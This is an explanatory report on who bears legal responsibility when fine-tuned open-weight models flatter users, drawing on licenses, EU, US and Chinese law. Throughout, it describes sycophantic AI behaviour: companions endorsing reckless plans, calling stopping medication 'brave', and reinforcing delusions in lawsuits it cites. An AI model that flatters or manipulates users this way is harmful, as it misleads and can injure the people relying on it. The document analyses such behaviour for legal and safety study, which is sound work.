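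Some license changes comply with the parent model's terms. Apache 2.0 lets fine-tuners put different terms on their own modifications. OpenRAIL-M does too if the new license includes "at minimum" the same use restrictions, according to the text in ScanCode LicenseDB. The study also relied on tags, and an uploader who chose the wrong tag may still have included the parent's license among the files. Laufer and colleagues suggest that developers' preference for openness outweighs their fear of enforcement, but uploaders who pick a familiar license without reading the parent's would produce much the same pattern.

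Putting a new license on a model doesn't remove the original conditions, because a fine-tuner can't grant rights they don't have. If copyright protects the weights, a startup that relies in good faith on a hobbyist's MIT tag could still infringe it. But the tag would help the startup argue that it never agreed to a contract with the original developer.

Some fine-tuners pass the terms on. Meta lets people fine-tune Llama for languages the model doesn't officially support if they follow Meta's license and use policy. Bode, a Portuguese-language fine-tune of Llama, comes with a *Bode Acceptable Use Policy* that repeats Meta's bans on deception and on hiding known dangers, with "Bode" in place of "Llama".

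### What "as is" means for an injured user

Apache 2.0, MIT and the Llama 4 license all provide the model "as is", without warranty. If customers left the companion app because the model flattered them into bad decisions, the startup would struggle to recover its losses from the developer or the hobbyists. Apache 2.0 excludes liability for all damages unless the law requires otherwise, while the liability clause in the Llama 4 license lists lost profits and indirect, punitive and similar damages, but not direct ones.

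These terms govern the relationship between whoever grants the license and whoever receives it. The woman with the bakery is neither, and two other parties can't normally sign away her right to sue. Meta could argue that she agreed by "using" the model through the app, but she has never seen the license, so the argument is weak in the same way as it is for terms linked at the bottom of a web page. She may have accepted the startup's own terms of service, which are a separate contract. Whether she has a valid claim, and against whom, depends on the liability law where she lives.

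Meta's license also contains an indemnity, which requires anyone who uses or distributes Llama 4 to cover Meta's losses from third-party claims that result from that use or distribution. If a court ordered Meta to pay the woman $50,000 because of what the companion told her, Meta could demand the money from the startup and perhaps from the hobbyist who published the fine-tune. Meta would still owe her the $50,000, whether or not it recovered the money. The indemnity is worth little to Meta if the hobbyist has no money or never validly accepted the license.

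The indemnity may also end when the license does. The agreement lists the sections that survive termination, and the one containing the indemnity isn't among them. If a fine-tuner broke the use policy and Meta terminated the license, the fine-tuner could argue that it no longer had to cover later claims.

A deployer may promise its customers more than the developer does, for example that its companion won't endorse reckless plans. Under Apache 2.0, the deployer makes that promise only on its own behalf, and must compensate the original developer if the promise leads to a claim against the developer.

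### Should a license regulate behavior?

Supporters of behavioral terms want a rule that stays with the files after the developer loses control of them. OpenRAIL-M includes use restrictions to give developers legal grounds to act against misuse. Chae and colleagues argue that a use policy can help even if nobody sues, because it sets expectations about conduct. This is plausible, but they point out that nobody has yet measured whether such policies reduce misuse.

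Critics object that private companies are making rules for everyone else. Kevin Klyman, whose work Chae and colleagues cite, notes that the forbidden uses differ considerably between developers and that enforcement lacks transparency. On this view, a restriction is justified only if it is clear, predictable and proportionate, and society broadly agrees that the conduct is wrong. A ban on fraud easily meets that standard, but a ban on flattery probably doesn't, because flattery is much harder to define.

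Use restrictions also conflict with the Open Source Definition, which prohibits licenses from discriminating against any field of activity. A model with such restrictions therefore isn't open source under that definition, and this matters for some exemptions in European law.

A vague restriction could even discourage fine-tuners from making a model more candid. DeepSeek's earlier license restricted "inappropriate" content, and DeepSeek might have used that term to object to a fine-tune that gave uncensored answers about the Tiananmen Square massacre. It released R1 under the MIT license instead, so Perplexity and Microsoft could publish their less censored versions without risking such an objection.

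Chae and colleagues propose a revised Apache license with a use policy attached. The developer could terminate the license immediately for a serious breach, and fine-tuners would have to state in the model card that they had changed the model. An expanded warranty disclaimer would have users acknowledge that the model may produce false or biased content. The revision would remove the conflict between Apache 2.0 and a separate use policy, but it would not make the weights copyrightable or let the developer see what people do with them.

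The policy they attach is Meta's for Llama 4, so it doesn't cover flattery either. It might be more practical for the license to require the short model-card entry on traits. Anyone could check for the entry without having to decide how much praise is too much.

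## Whom does European Union law hold responsible?

The European Union laws most relevant to a fine-tuned model that flatters users are the AI Act and the new Product Liability Directive. Both put most of the responsibility on the company that offers the finished app. Under the AI Act, a fine-tuner hardly ever becomes responsible for the model they changed, because the European Commission judges changes mainly by how much computing they took, and changing a behavioral trait takes very little. The Directive takes into account how dangerous a change made the product, but it exempts hobbyists who give their work away and doesn't cover purely financial losses.

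### Providers and deployers in the AI Act

The AI Act has separate rules for models and for the products built on them. Llama-3.1-8B is a *general-purpose AI model*, and a companion app is an *AI system*. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the Act's current text. The *provider* of a model or system is whoever develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the market under their own name, even for free. A *deployer* is someone who uses a system for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes.

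Under the Act, the startup from the imaginary chain is therefore a system provider, although it deploys the model in the everyday sense. A care home that set up the app for its residents would be a deployer. The woman with the bakery has no duties because she uses the app privately.

Model providers must keep technical documentation for the authorities, including test results, and inform companies that build on the model. They must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single calculations), and its provider must then assess and reduce those risks. Providers can show compliance by following a voluntary Code of Practice, but the code's commitments on systemic risk are optional for smaller models such as Llama-3.1-8B. These commitments don't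 require anyone to test a typical hobbyist's fine-tune for any behavioral tendencies they cover.

### When a fine-tuner becomes a model provider

The Act doesn't specify when changing a model makes someone its provider. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a fine-tuner becomes the provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. Fine-tuners who can't find out or estimate the original's compute use a fixed threshold instead.

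| What the fine-tuner knows | Threshold for the modification |
|---|---|
| The original's training compute | One third of it |
| Only that the original poses systemic risk | One third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations |
| Only that the original is another general-purpose model | One third of 10²³, or about 3.3 × 10²² operations |

Fine-tuners who cross the threshold have to document only their own changes. Their copyright policy and content summary cover only the data they added. If the original model poses systemic risk, however, they also have to assess and reduce that risk.

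A company can also become a model provider without training anything. If a developer releases a model outside the EU and clearly rules out its use in the EU, a company that builds the model into a product for the EU market becomes the model's provider. Meta's terms for Llama 4's multimodal models probably don't clearly rule out EU use, since they let people in the EU use products that contain those models.

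### The numbers for a warm Llama

The guidelines approximate the training compute of a large language model as

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens,

where the parameters are the model's weights and a token is a word or part of a word. If Meta trained Llama-3.1-8B on 15 trillion tokens, the original took

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ operations,

and a third of that is 2.4 × 10²³.

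The warmth experiment trained on 3,667 replies, with two passes through the data. Allowing a generous 1,024 tokens for each reply and the messages before it gives about 7.5 million training tokens, so the fine-tune took roughly

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (7.5 × 10⁶) = 3.6 × 10¹⁷ operations.

That is about 670,000 times below the threshold. An adapter needs even less compute than the formula gives, because most of the weights don't change. The size of Meta's dataset hardly matters either, because under the fixed threshold of 3.3 × 10²², the fine-tune would still be about 90,000 times below it.

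The number of weights is the same in both calculations, so it cancels out. A fine-tuner therefore reaches the threshold only by training on a third as many tokens as the original developer did. For this model, the threshold is 5 trillion tokens, or about a billion conversations like the 1,617 in the experiment. Yet training on those 1,617 raised the model's error rate by 13 percentage points when users were sad.

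Larger projects also fall far short. Microsoft trained MAI-DS-R1 on about 460,000 examples, which would total less than a billion tokens even at 2,000 tokens each. Most of the language models in the Commission's worked examples were trained on 3.3 to 36 trillion tokens.

Quantizing a model or writing a system prompt involves no training. When the European Commission estimates a merged model's cumulative compute, it includes the training of the combined weights, but it doesn't explain whether someone who merges two models must count that training as part of their modification. If only the parent models' fine-tuning counts, the second hobbyist's merge is also far below the threshold.

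### Why the threshold is so high

The Commission expects a model to change significantly when somebody trains it with a third of the original compute. Such training also usually involves a lot of new data, which makes a copyright policy and a content summary worthwhile. For models with systemic risk, the Commission adds that the original developer couldn't reasonably foresee the effects of such a large change. It set the threshold relative to the original compute because training a large model on a dataset takes more compute than training a small model on the same data. It acknowledges that few modifications may currently meet the threshold, and expects the number to grow.

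The European Commission gives a more practical reason in its published answers to common questions. It wants the vast majority of developers to be able to build on existing models without an excessive regulatory burden. This concern is serious because so many derivatives come from individuals.

Lawyers have focused on the uncertainty. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) notes that regulators will decide case by case what counts as a significant change. *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, suggests settling responsibility by contract, but the startup and the hobbyist have no contract with each other except perhaps a license.

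The evidence on traits supports a different objection, that compute is the wrong thing to measure. A threshold low enough to cover the warmth fine-tune would also cover nearly every harmless fine-tune for coding or translation, so it would add a great deal of paperwork without identifying which models flatter users.

In the Commission's defense, it was trying to detect changes in generality, capabilities and systemic risk, and flattery isn't obviously any of these. The Commission also calls compute an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities. Since the one-third figure is only an indicator, a regulator could in theory apply the underlying test to a small fine-tune. The warm Llama-8B lost almost 9 points on a test of broad knowledge, which is arguably a significant change in capabilities. But the Commission's answers to common questions describe passing the one-third threshold as the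 specific case in which a fine-tuner becomes a provider, so hobbyists have little reason to expect a regulator to apply the underlying test to them. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### What open-source status removes

Even a fine-tuner who crossed the threshold might not have to report any behavioral tests. Providers of free and open-source models without systemic risk don't have to write the technical documentation, where test results would go. They also don't have to appoint a representative in the EU or inform companies that build on the model. They still need a copyright policy and a summary of the training content.

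To qualify, they must publish the model's weights and information about its architecture and use, including its capabilities and limitations. A known tendency to agree with upset users could reasonably count as a limitation, though the European Commission doesn't mention such tendencies.

Kimi K3's license probably wouldn't count as open source under the Commission's definition, because the Commission doesn't accept licenses that require a separate commercial agreement for specific uses. It does accept narrow, proportionate bans on uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, which makes its definition looser than the Open Source Definition.

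Many hobbyists won't need the exemption. Under the Act, a model reaches the market only when someone supplies it in the course of a commercial activity, so someone who shares a fine-tune purely as a hobby has a good argument that they aren't a provider.

### Rules that don't depend on compute

Some rules apply to AI systems regardless of how much training went into them, even if they are released as open source. In the text that Osborne Clarke reproduces, two bans on manipulation come closest to covering flattery. The first covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision. The second covers exploiting someone's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Both apply only if the system materially distorts behavior in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause,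 significant harm.

A user who resigns and loses her savings because a companion app praised her budget may well have suffered significant harm. But the startup chose the model because users liked it and didn't know that it flattered them, so its choice hardly counts as a "purposefully" manipulative technique. The case against the startup would be much stronger if it had measured the flattery, seen that it kept people subscribed and left it in place. The second ban doesn't contain the word "purposefully", so it could apply to an app that exploits teenagers' inexperience. Its list of vulnerabilities doesn't include loneliness, although a court might treat severe isolation as a social situation.

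In 2026 EU lawmakers banned providers from marketing a system that produces sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, if its training makes this result foreseeable and reproducible and it lacks reasonable safeguards. This ban is broader than the manipulation bans, which contain no clause about foreseeable results and safeguards. If they did, a startup couldn't defend itself by saying that it had never tested for flattery.

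Chatbot providers must also make sure users know they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious. That duty would stop a companion character from passing as human, but an app that discloses it is an AI can still approve of every plan its users describe.

The strictest rules apply to high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment, education or medical devices. Responsibility under these rules can move to someone who modifies a system. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, gives the example of a company that uses a general-purpose chat system to rank job applicants. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system because it changed the system's purpose, even if it didn't change any weights. The startup would be in the same position if it offered its companion to employers to screen candidates. Training the companion to be warmer wouldn't have this effect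 as long as its purpose stayed the same.

Schnurr finds that small changes in use are harder to classify, such as when HR staff use a general assistant to compare candidates. According to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), under a draft guideline the Commission would treat a system as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly applicable without excluding high-risk uses.

The 2026 amendments, which took effect on July 27, postponed the high-risk rules but not the duty to identify chatbots. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) and Mayer Brown report the new dates.

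| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| August 2, 2025 | Duties for providers of new general-purpose models |
| August 2, 2026 | Fines for model providers, and the duty to identify chatbots |
| December 2, 2026 | The ban on sexual images without consent, and machine-readable marking of AI output by older systems |
| August 2, 2027 | Duties for models released before August 2, 2025 |
| December 2, 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment |
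| August 2, 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products |

Fines for model providers can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the responsible office has so far relied mainly on technical discussions with companies.

### The Product Liability Directive

The AI Act sets obligations for companies, while product liability law determines who compensates an injured person. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for injuries caused by defective products, even if they weren't careless. It applies to products placed on the market after December 8, 2026, a date that a correction in May moved forward by one day. Older products remain under the previous rules, which left unclear whether software counted as a product.

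The new directive removes that uncertainty. The preamble to the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), in the version prepared for signature, confirms that AI systems are products even when people use them over the internet. But it also says that information, such as the contents of an e-book, is not a product. A startup could argue that its companion's bad advice is information. The injured user would answer that the app wrote the advice while running, and that the preamble recognizes that running software can cause damage. Courts will have to decide how to distinguish information from the execution of software.

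A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. Courts must consider foreseeable uses and the needs of the intended users, so a companion app for lonely people may have to be safer for someone in distress than a coding assistant. Warnings don't make an otherwise defective product safe, so a startup can't escape liability by mentioning in a model card or its terms of service that the companion sometimes flatters people.

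The test for modifications also differs from the one in the AI Act. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it commercially becomes liable as a manufacturer. Product safety rules determine what is substantial. If they set no threshold, a modification is substantial when it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's risk assessment didn't foresee, and also creates a new hazard or increases the risk. So a fine-tune that uses little compute but makes a model much less reliable for sad users could qualify. The Commission's one-third threshold doesn't apply here, because its guidelines don't cover liability law.

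An update can also bring an older product under the new directive. If a startup that launched its app in 2025 substantially modifies the model in 2027, the European Union treats the modified app as a product supplied in 2027.

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological injury, damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, and loss of private data, but not purely financial losses. For psychological injury, a doctor would have to certify a condition that affects the person's general health and could require treatment, so ordinary disappointment with a flattering companion isn't enough.

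People sue under national law, which all 27 member states must align with the directive by December 9, 2026. In June, only about a third had published draft bills, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). In a country that misses the deadline, an injured user may temporarily have to rely on the old rules.

### One companion app under both laws

Suppose the startup is based in Lyon and launches its app in January 2027. The app uses an affectionate fine-tune of Llama-3.1-8B that a hobbyist gave away. A user tells the companion that he wants to stop taking his blood-pressure medication, and it calls this "incredibly brave", as some models in Roe and colleagues' experiments did. He stops and has a stroke, and his medical costs and lost income come to €80,000.

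| Party | AI Act | Product Liability Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Model provider, with until August 2027 to comply | May be liable as the maker of a component |
| Hobbyist | Almost certainly no duties | Exempt if the release was free, open-source and noncommercial |
| Startup | System provider; must identify the companion as AI and avoid prohibited manipulation | Liable as the app's manufacturer if the app was defective |

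None of the AI Act's duties in the table requires anyone to test the derivative for flattery, and the Act doesn't give the user a right to compensation. He would have to sue under the national law that implements the directive, and the startup is the obvious defendant. It can't avoid liability by blaming the free fine-tune, because a company that builds noncommercial free software into a commercial product is liable for that software's defects. The people who merged and quantized the model are exempt on the same terms as the hobbyist.

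A hobbyist can lose the exemption by charging for the fine-tune, which would make the supply commercial. Requiring personal data would also make it commercial if the hobbyist used the data for anything beyond the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. The exemption also covers only free and open-source software, which users can freely run, change and share, so a fine-tune that has to carry Llama's use restrictions may not qualify.

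Meta's position is harder to predict. Giving a model away can still be a commercial activity, and a model inside an app can be a component, so Meta could be liable. It would avoid liability if it could show that the defect probably didn't exist when it released the model. A paired test of the fine-tune against the original release could provide that evidence. If the startup's system prompt told the companion to encourage every plan, Meta could also blame the app's design.

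The user might reply that Meta's license authorized the fine-tuning. Under the directive, a manufacturer that authorizes or consents to a modification keeps control of the product and can't use the defense that a substantial modification introduced the defect later. According to the preamble, manufacturers don't consent to the addition of other components merely by making it technically possible or failing to prohibit it, but Meta's license expressly permits people to change the model. If courts accepted this argument, releasing a model under any license that allows fine-tuning would expose commercial developers to claims over derivatives they had never heard of.

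The user would have to show that the app was defective and caused his stroke, but European Union law makes this easier. Once he has presented a plausible case, a court can order the startup to hand over relevant evidence, such as test results. If the startup refuses, the court presumes that the app was defective. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, he only has to show that a defect, or its role in his injury, is likely, and he doesn't have to explain how the model works.

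Never having tested the model would do little to protect the startup. Under the directive, unlike under Meta's use policy, ignorance of a defect is a defense only if nobody could have discovered it with the scientific knowledge of the time. Published tests can already measure whether a model goes along with users' mistakes.

If both the startup and Meta were liable, the user could claim the full €80,000 from either, and whichever paid could seek a share from the other. The "as is" terms in their licenses and contracts wouldn't limit his claim, but his own fault could, for example if he had ignored his doctor's explicit warning. If the startup were outside the EU, he could claim from its importer or EU representative. As a last resort, he could in some circumstances sue the app store if it failed to name a responsible company within a month.

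The woman with the bakery would have no such claim because she lost her salary and savings, and the directive covers financial losses only if they result from an injury or another kind of damage on its list. If the bakery's failure led to diagnosed depression, she could seek the cost of therapy and the income she lost through illness, but not the money she put into the bakery. She would have to seek that money under national contract or negligence law, which the directive leaves in place.

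## Whom does the law in the United States and China hold responsible?

In a letter dated December 9, 42 US state and territorial Attorneys General (2025) told 13 AI companies that "sycophantic and delusional outputs" endanger the public and may break state law. They did not mention models that someone else has modified. A user injured by such a model could probably sue its original developer only as the maker of a component, which is harder than suing the company that runs the app. State laws on companion chatbots and China's new rules on human-like AI services mostly bind the company that serves users.

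### What the attorneys general demanded

The attorneys general define sycophancy as a model's single-minded pursuit of human approval, for instance by flattering users, validating their doubts, fueling their anger or urging them to act on impulse. This definition doesn't require a false statement, so it would cover a companion that merely encourages a user to resign on Friday. They define a "delusional" output as one that is false or likely to mislead, which on its face includes ordinary factual mistakes.

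In the letter, the attorneys general rely on existing state laws that require companies to warn users of risks, prohibit defective products and deceptive practices, and protect children's privacy online. They add that some chatbot replies may violate licensing rules for mental health advice or criminal laws, such as those against encouraging a crime.

They asked the companies to commit to 16 changes by January 16, 2026. These included testing models for harmful sycophancy before release and publishing the results, submitting to outside audits that regulators can review, and keeping a warning permanently visible on the chat screen. They also asked companies to notify users who have received harmful flattery, keep safety decisions separate from revenue decisions, and recall a product if they can't stop its dangerous outputs.

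At least five of the recipients (Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Perplexity) have published model weights. The attorneys general expect companies to keep monitoring and correcting outputs after release, and to recall a product if necessary. OpenAI can do this for ChatGPT but not for someone else's fine-tune of gpt-oss-120b. Microsoft and Perplexity have also released fine-tuned versions of DeepSeek-R1. The attorneys general don't say whether a company that fine-tunes another developer's model is responsible for flattery the model already had.

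They blame sycophancy partly on training with human feedback, such as thumbs-up ratings, and want companies to instruct the people who provide it. Such instructions would not have helped with OLMo-3, because the preferred replies in its training data were no more agreeable than the rejected ones. They also demand that companies report their datasets and sources. Those reports might have pointed to the cause, which was the two Qwen models that wrote many of the replies.

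### When is a model's developer a component maker?

In the United States, product liability is mostly state law. The most relevant ruling so far is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024. He had spent months talking to the app's characters. She also sued Google, where Character.AI's founders had developed the language model LaMDA.

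Under Florida law, a component maker is liable if its component was defective and caused the harm. A maker whose component was not defective can still be liable if it substantially participated in integrating the component into the finished product, and that integration made the product defective and caused the harm.

In May 2025, the court let Garcia's claims against Google proceed. The judge wrote that Google would not have supplied a component if Character Technologies had merely used technology similar to what Google had made public. She compared this to a case in which a brand-name drug company did not become a supplier when a generic drug maker copied its label. But Garcia alleged that the underlying model was first built at Google, and that Google contributed intellectual property and provided specialized processors without which the app would not have existed.

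At that stage, a judge has to assume the allegations are true. Google disputed them, and a spokesperson told Law360 (*Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*) that the company had not created any component of the app. Google and Character Technologies agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia, so no jury decided whether the app was defective or whether Google shared the blame.

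Open weights fall between the two situations in the ruling. A startup that builds a companion on Llama uses a file that Meta made, which looks more like a component than a published idea does. But Meta doesn't help build the app and may not know it exists, so it hardly participates in the integration. A user who sued Meta would therefore need to show that the original release was defective. Her argument would be plausible if the release flattered users as much as the companion does, but weak if a paired test showed that most of the flattery came from the hobbyist's fine-tune.

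The court also allowed a claim that Google had aided and abetted Character Technologies. That claim requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing and substantial help with it. Garcia pointed to Google's internal research on the dangers of its models and to computing services that Google had tailored to Character Technologies' needs. A developer that offers the same weights to everyone and has never heard of the startup would be much harder to sue on this basis.

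### What if someone else changed the product?

Two decisions by New York's highest court show how a later modification affects the original manufacturer's liability. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a worker injured his hand in a plastic-molding machine after his employer had cut a hole in its safety gate. The court held that a manufacturer is not liable when a substantial modification makes a safe product defective. In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), a teenage employee was hurt using a meat grinder after someone had removed its safety guard. The court held that the manufacturer could still be liable for failing to warn about the danger of such a modification, even if the grinder's design was not defective.

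By analogy, Meta wouldn't be responsible for a fine-tune that turned a reasonably safe model into a dangerous one, but it might have to warn fine-tuners about risks it could foresee. The Oxford team's warmth experiment has been public since 2025, so a developer can hardly claim nobody knew that friendliness training could make a model less accurate. A sentence in the original model card might be enough warning.

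The analogy is imperfect because the maker of the molding machine didn't invite customers to cut holes in the gate, whereas Meta's license expressly permits fine-tuning. A court could expect more of Meta for that reason, or it could reason that a general-purpose model is meant to be adapted and that whoever adapts it is best placed to check the result. Rules on modified products also differ between states.

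The hobbyist would normally face at most a negligence claim for giving away a fine-tune. Strict product liability, which doesn't require proof of carelessness, generally applies only to businesses that sell or distribute products. The startup doesn't have this protection, because the maker of a finished product is liable for defective parts it got from others.

### Is flattery a defect?

Even the startup could argue that a flattering reply isn't a product defect. Character Technologies argued that strict liability didn't apply to its chatbot because software is not a tangible good. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* reports that the Florida court refused to dismiss the claim on that ground. But the judge allowed product claims only over defects in the app, not over its ideas and expressions.

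Flattery could count as a design feature or as expression. A tendency to agree with users that was trained into the weights looks like a design feature, while one piece of bad advice looks more like expression. The defendants also argued that the chatbot's replies were speech that users had a constitutional right to receive. The judge was "not prepared" to accept this at such an early stage, so the question remains open.

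In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman writes that generative AI is biased toward telling people what they want to hear, which makes this sort of encouragement inherent in current models. If all models flatter, it is harder to show that one of them is defective for doing so, because in many states the plaintiff has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have avoided or reduced the harm.

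For a derivative model, the original release may be that alternative. The warm Llama-8B in the Oxford experiment made about 15 more errors per hundred questions than Meta's version when the user was both sad and mistaken. A plaintiff could point out that the more accurate version was available for free on the same website. The startup would reply that the original is a dull companion, and a court would have to weigh the value of the derivative's warmth against its additional errors.

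Sycophancy is more central to other lawsuits. The Chinese law article *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (Dong and Wang, 2026) cites *Lyons v. OpenAI*, a December 2025 case about a man who killed his mother and himself. ChatGPT had allegedly reinforced his paranoid delusions by going along with them. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of a 16-year-old are suing over his suicide.

Both suits concern ChatGPT, whose models OpenAI trains and runs itself. Garcia's complaint was about Character.AI's own model. None of these cases involves dividing responsibility between a developer and an unrelated party who fine-tuned the developer's weights, and no US court appears to have ruled on that question in a case about flattery.

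### Whom do companion chatbot laws call the operator?

California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, applies to the "operator," meaning anyone who makes a companion chatbot platform available to a user in the state. New York's law, in force since November 2025, applies to anyone who operates or provides an AI companion. The startup would be an operator under both laws even if it had never trained a model, while Meta and the hobbyists would be operators only if they ran companion services themselves.

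Dong and Wang compare how California and New York law define AI companions. California's definition covers systems that interact in a human-like way and sustain a relationship with the user. It excludes customer-service bots, video game characters that discuss only the game, and simple voice assistants. New York's covers systems that remember the user, raise emotional topics unprompted and sustain a personal conversation. A change in traits could therefore bring a product under these laws. If a company replaced a plain assistant with a fine-tune that remembers users' troubles and asks how they feel, it might become the operator of a companion without planning to.

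Neither law addresses ordinary flattery. Both laws require operators to make clear that users are talking to an AI and to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. California adds protections for minors, including a reminder every three hours to take a break. An early version of SB 243 would have required operators to take steps against unpredictable rewards and other ways of encouraging people to chat more, but lawmakers dropped that clause.

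*价值嵌入与程序防御* (Xin, 2026) compares the two state laws with China's draft rules and concludes that American law leaves users to decide what kind of relationship they want with an AI, intervening only to prevent extremes such as suicide. The woman with the bakery would learn that her companion is an AI, but the operator could still let it approve her budget. California lets people sue an operator that breaks the law and recover their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, but she would first have to identify a violation.

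Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced a federal bill, the AI LEAD Act, in September 2025, but it has not become law. It would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers over defective designs and missing warnings. Under the bill, a deployer that substantially modified a system could be liable as if it were the developer.

A startup that fine-tuned Llama into a companion would clearly be at risk under that rule. The outcome is less clear if the startup downloaded a hobbyist's fine-tune, because the startup might not have modified the model and the hobbyist might never have deployed it.

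### When the deployer cannot pay

Plaintiffs who win a lawsuit can collect only what the defendant is able to pay. Several families sued Character Technologies, claiming that their teenage children had died by suicide or harmed themselves after using its platform. The company later filed for bankruptcy, on October 12, 2026, with more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*.

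By then the company had begun to build on other developers' models. In an August 2024 statement quoted by Willison (2024), it said it saw an advantage in "making greater use of third-party LLMs alongside our own." Its chief executive, Colin Adams, told the bankruptcy court that the company had saved money by "post-training open-weight models rather than developing proprietary foundation models." Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) took that quotation from the news site 404 Media's report on the court filing.

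Character.AI was therefore a fine-tuner as well as a deployer. Neither statement names the models, so it is unclear whose weights the characters ran on or when each character switched models. Sewell Setzer's conversations took place before the August 2024 statement.

Character.ai saved money partly by modifying open models, and also by using cheaper processors and cutting jobs. Its computing bill fell from $13.8 million a month in 2024 to about $7 million in the first eight months of 2026. Its revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month, and in August the company was still losing $8 million to $9 million a month. *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that legal costs contributed to the bankruptcy, but that the company said its business would have been unsustainable even without them.

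A bankruptcy filing generally pauses lawsuits against the company, and anyone with a claim becomes one of its creditors. When Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy, it planned to auction its assets, with a $20 million bid from Disney as the baseline, Law360 reports. Suppose an auction raised $35 million, existing creditors were owed $50 million, and a family then won a $20 million judgment. If all creditors ranked equally, they would get 50 cents on the dollar, and the family would receive $10 million. In practice, secured lenders and the costs of the bankruptcy are paid first, so without insurance the family could receive far less.

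The buyer in such a sale usually acquires the assets without most of the seller's debts. The characters can keep talking to users, perhaps with the same fine-tuned weights, while people injured before the sale have no claim against the new owner. Bot Mutiny reports that a coalition of state attorneys general told the court on October 14 that any sale must address child safety, age checks and privacy. A buyer could meet those conditions without testing whether the characters flatter adults.

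An unpaid claimant has good reason to look for another defendant. Google was an obvious one in Garcia's case because it had money and close ties to the app. For a companion built from open weights, the wealthiest party is often the original developer, which may have no ties to the app. If the developer had to pay, it could recover little from the bankrupt company, even with an indemnity like the one in Meta's license.

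### China's rules on human-like services

China has rules that directly address flattery. The Cyberspace Administration of China published a draft in December 2025 and issued the final version with four other agencies on April 10, 2026. The rules took effect on July 15. They cover services that provide continuing emotional interaction to the public in China by imitating a person's character, thinking and way of communicating. Customer service, work assistants and educational tools are exempt if they don't involve such interaction.

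China's rules for AI companion services ban "excessively catering to users," as Latham & Watkins translates the phrase in *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). Flattery breaks this rule only if it also leads to emotional dependence or addiction and damages the user's real relationships. A companion that praised one faulty budget would not break the rule.

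Another ban covers psychological manipulation that leads users to make unreasonable decisions against their own interests. This ban fits the bakery case better, but it would apply only if a regulator treated accidental flattery as manipulation. Providers must also step in when they find that a user is facing or has suffered a major financial loss, and must contact the user's guardian or emergency contact, according to the law firm City-Yuwa's Japanese translation of the full text (2026). That duty might apply once the woman was losing her savings, but probably not while she was still planning.

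The rules bind the providers of these services and the app stores that distribute them. Dong and Wang point out that the draft defined a provider as an organization or individual that uses AI to provide human-like interaction, but that the final version doesn't define the term. Neither version distinguishes a company that runs an app from one that supplies the underlying model.

Who fine-tuned the model matters most for the rules on training data. A provider that pretrains or fine-tunes a model must use lawfully obtained data, check it regularly and assess the safety of any synthetic data. The conversations that GPT-4o rewrote for the warmth experiment would count as synthetic. A startup that fine-tuned its own companion would clearly have these duties. If it used a hobbyist's fine-tune instead, it is unclear whether anyone would have to examine the ten thousand role-play dialogues used to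 train it.

Dong and Wang propose separate duties for "direct" providers, which serve users, and "indirect" providers, which supply models or other key technology. A supplier of a general-purpose model would be responsible mainly for its own training and basic safety. It would take on more responsibility if it kept supplying the model to a customer without reasonable limits when it knew, or should have known, that the customer was using it for emotional companionship. Their proposal suits companies that run a model on their own servers, because they can monitor requests and cut off a customer, but Alibaba can't do either for Qwen weights that someone has already downloaded.

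The Chinese rules are better suited to small fine-tunes than the European Commission's compute threshold. A provider must carry out a safety assessment before launch, when new technology significantly changes the service, and when it reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. A fine-tune that took an hour to train could trigger a new assessment if it changed the companion enough. The assessment must cover matters such as training data, complaints and users in crisis, but the rules don't specifically require a comparison with the original release.

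Fines range from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $15,000) for serious violations or a refusal to correct them, and can reach 200,000 yuan if someone's life or health is harmed. The provider of a successful app could easily afford this. Regulators can also order a provider to stop the service, and app stores must act against apps that break the rules, possibly by removing them.

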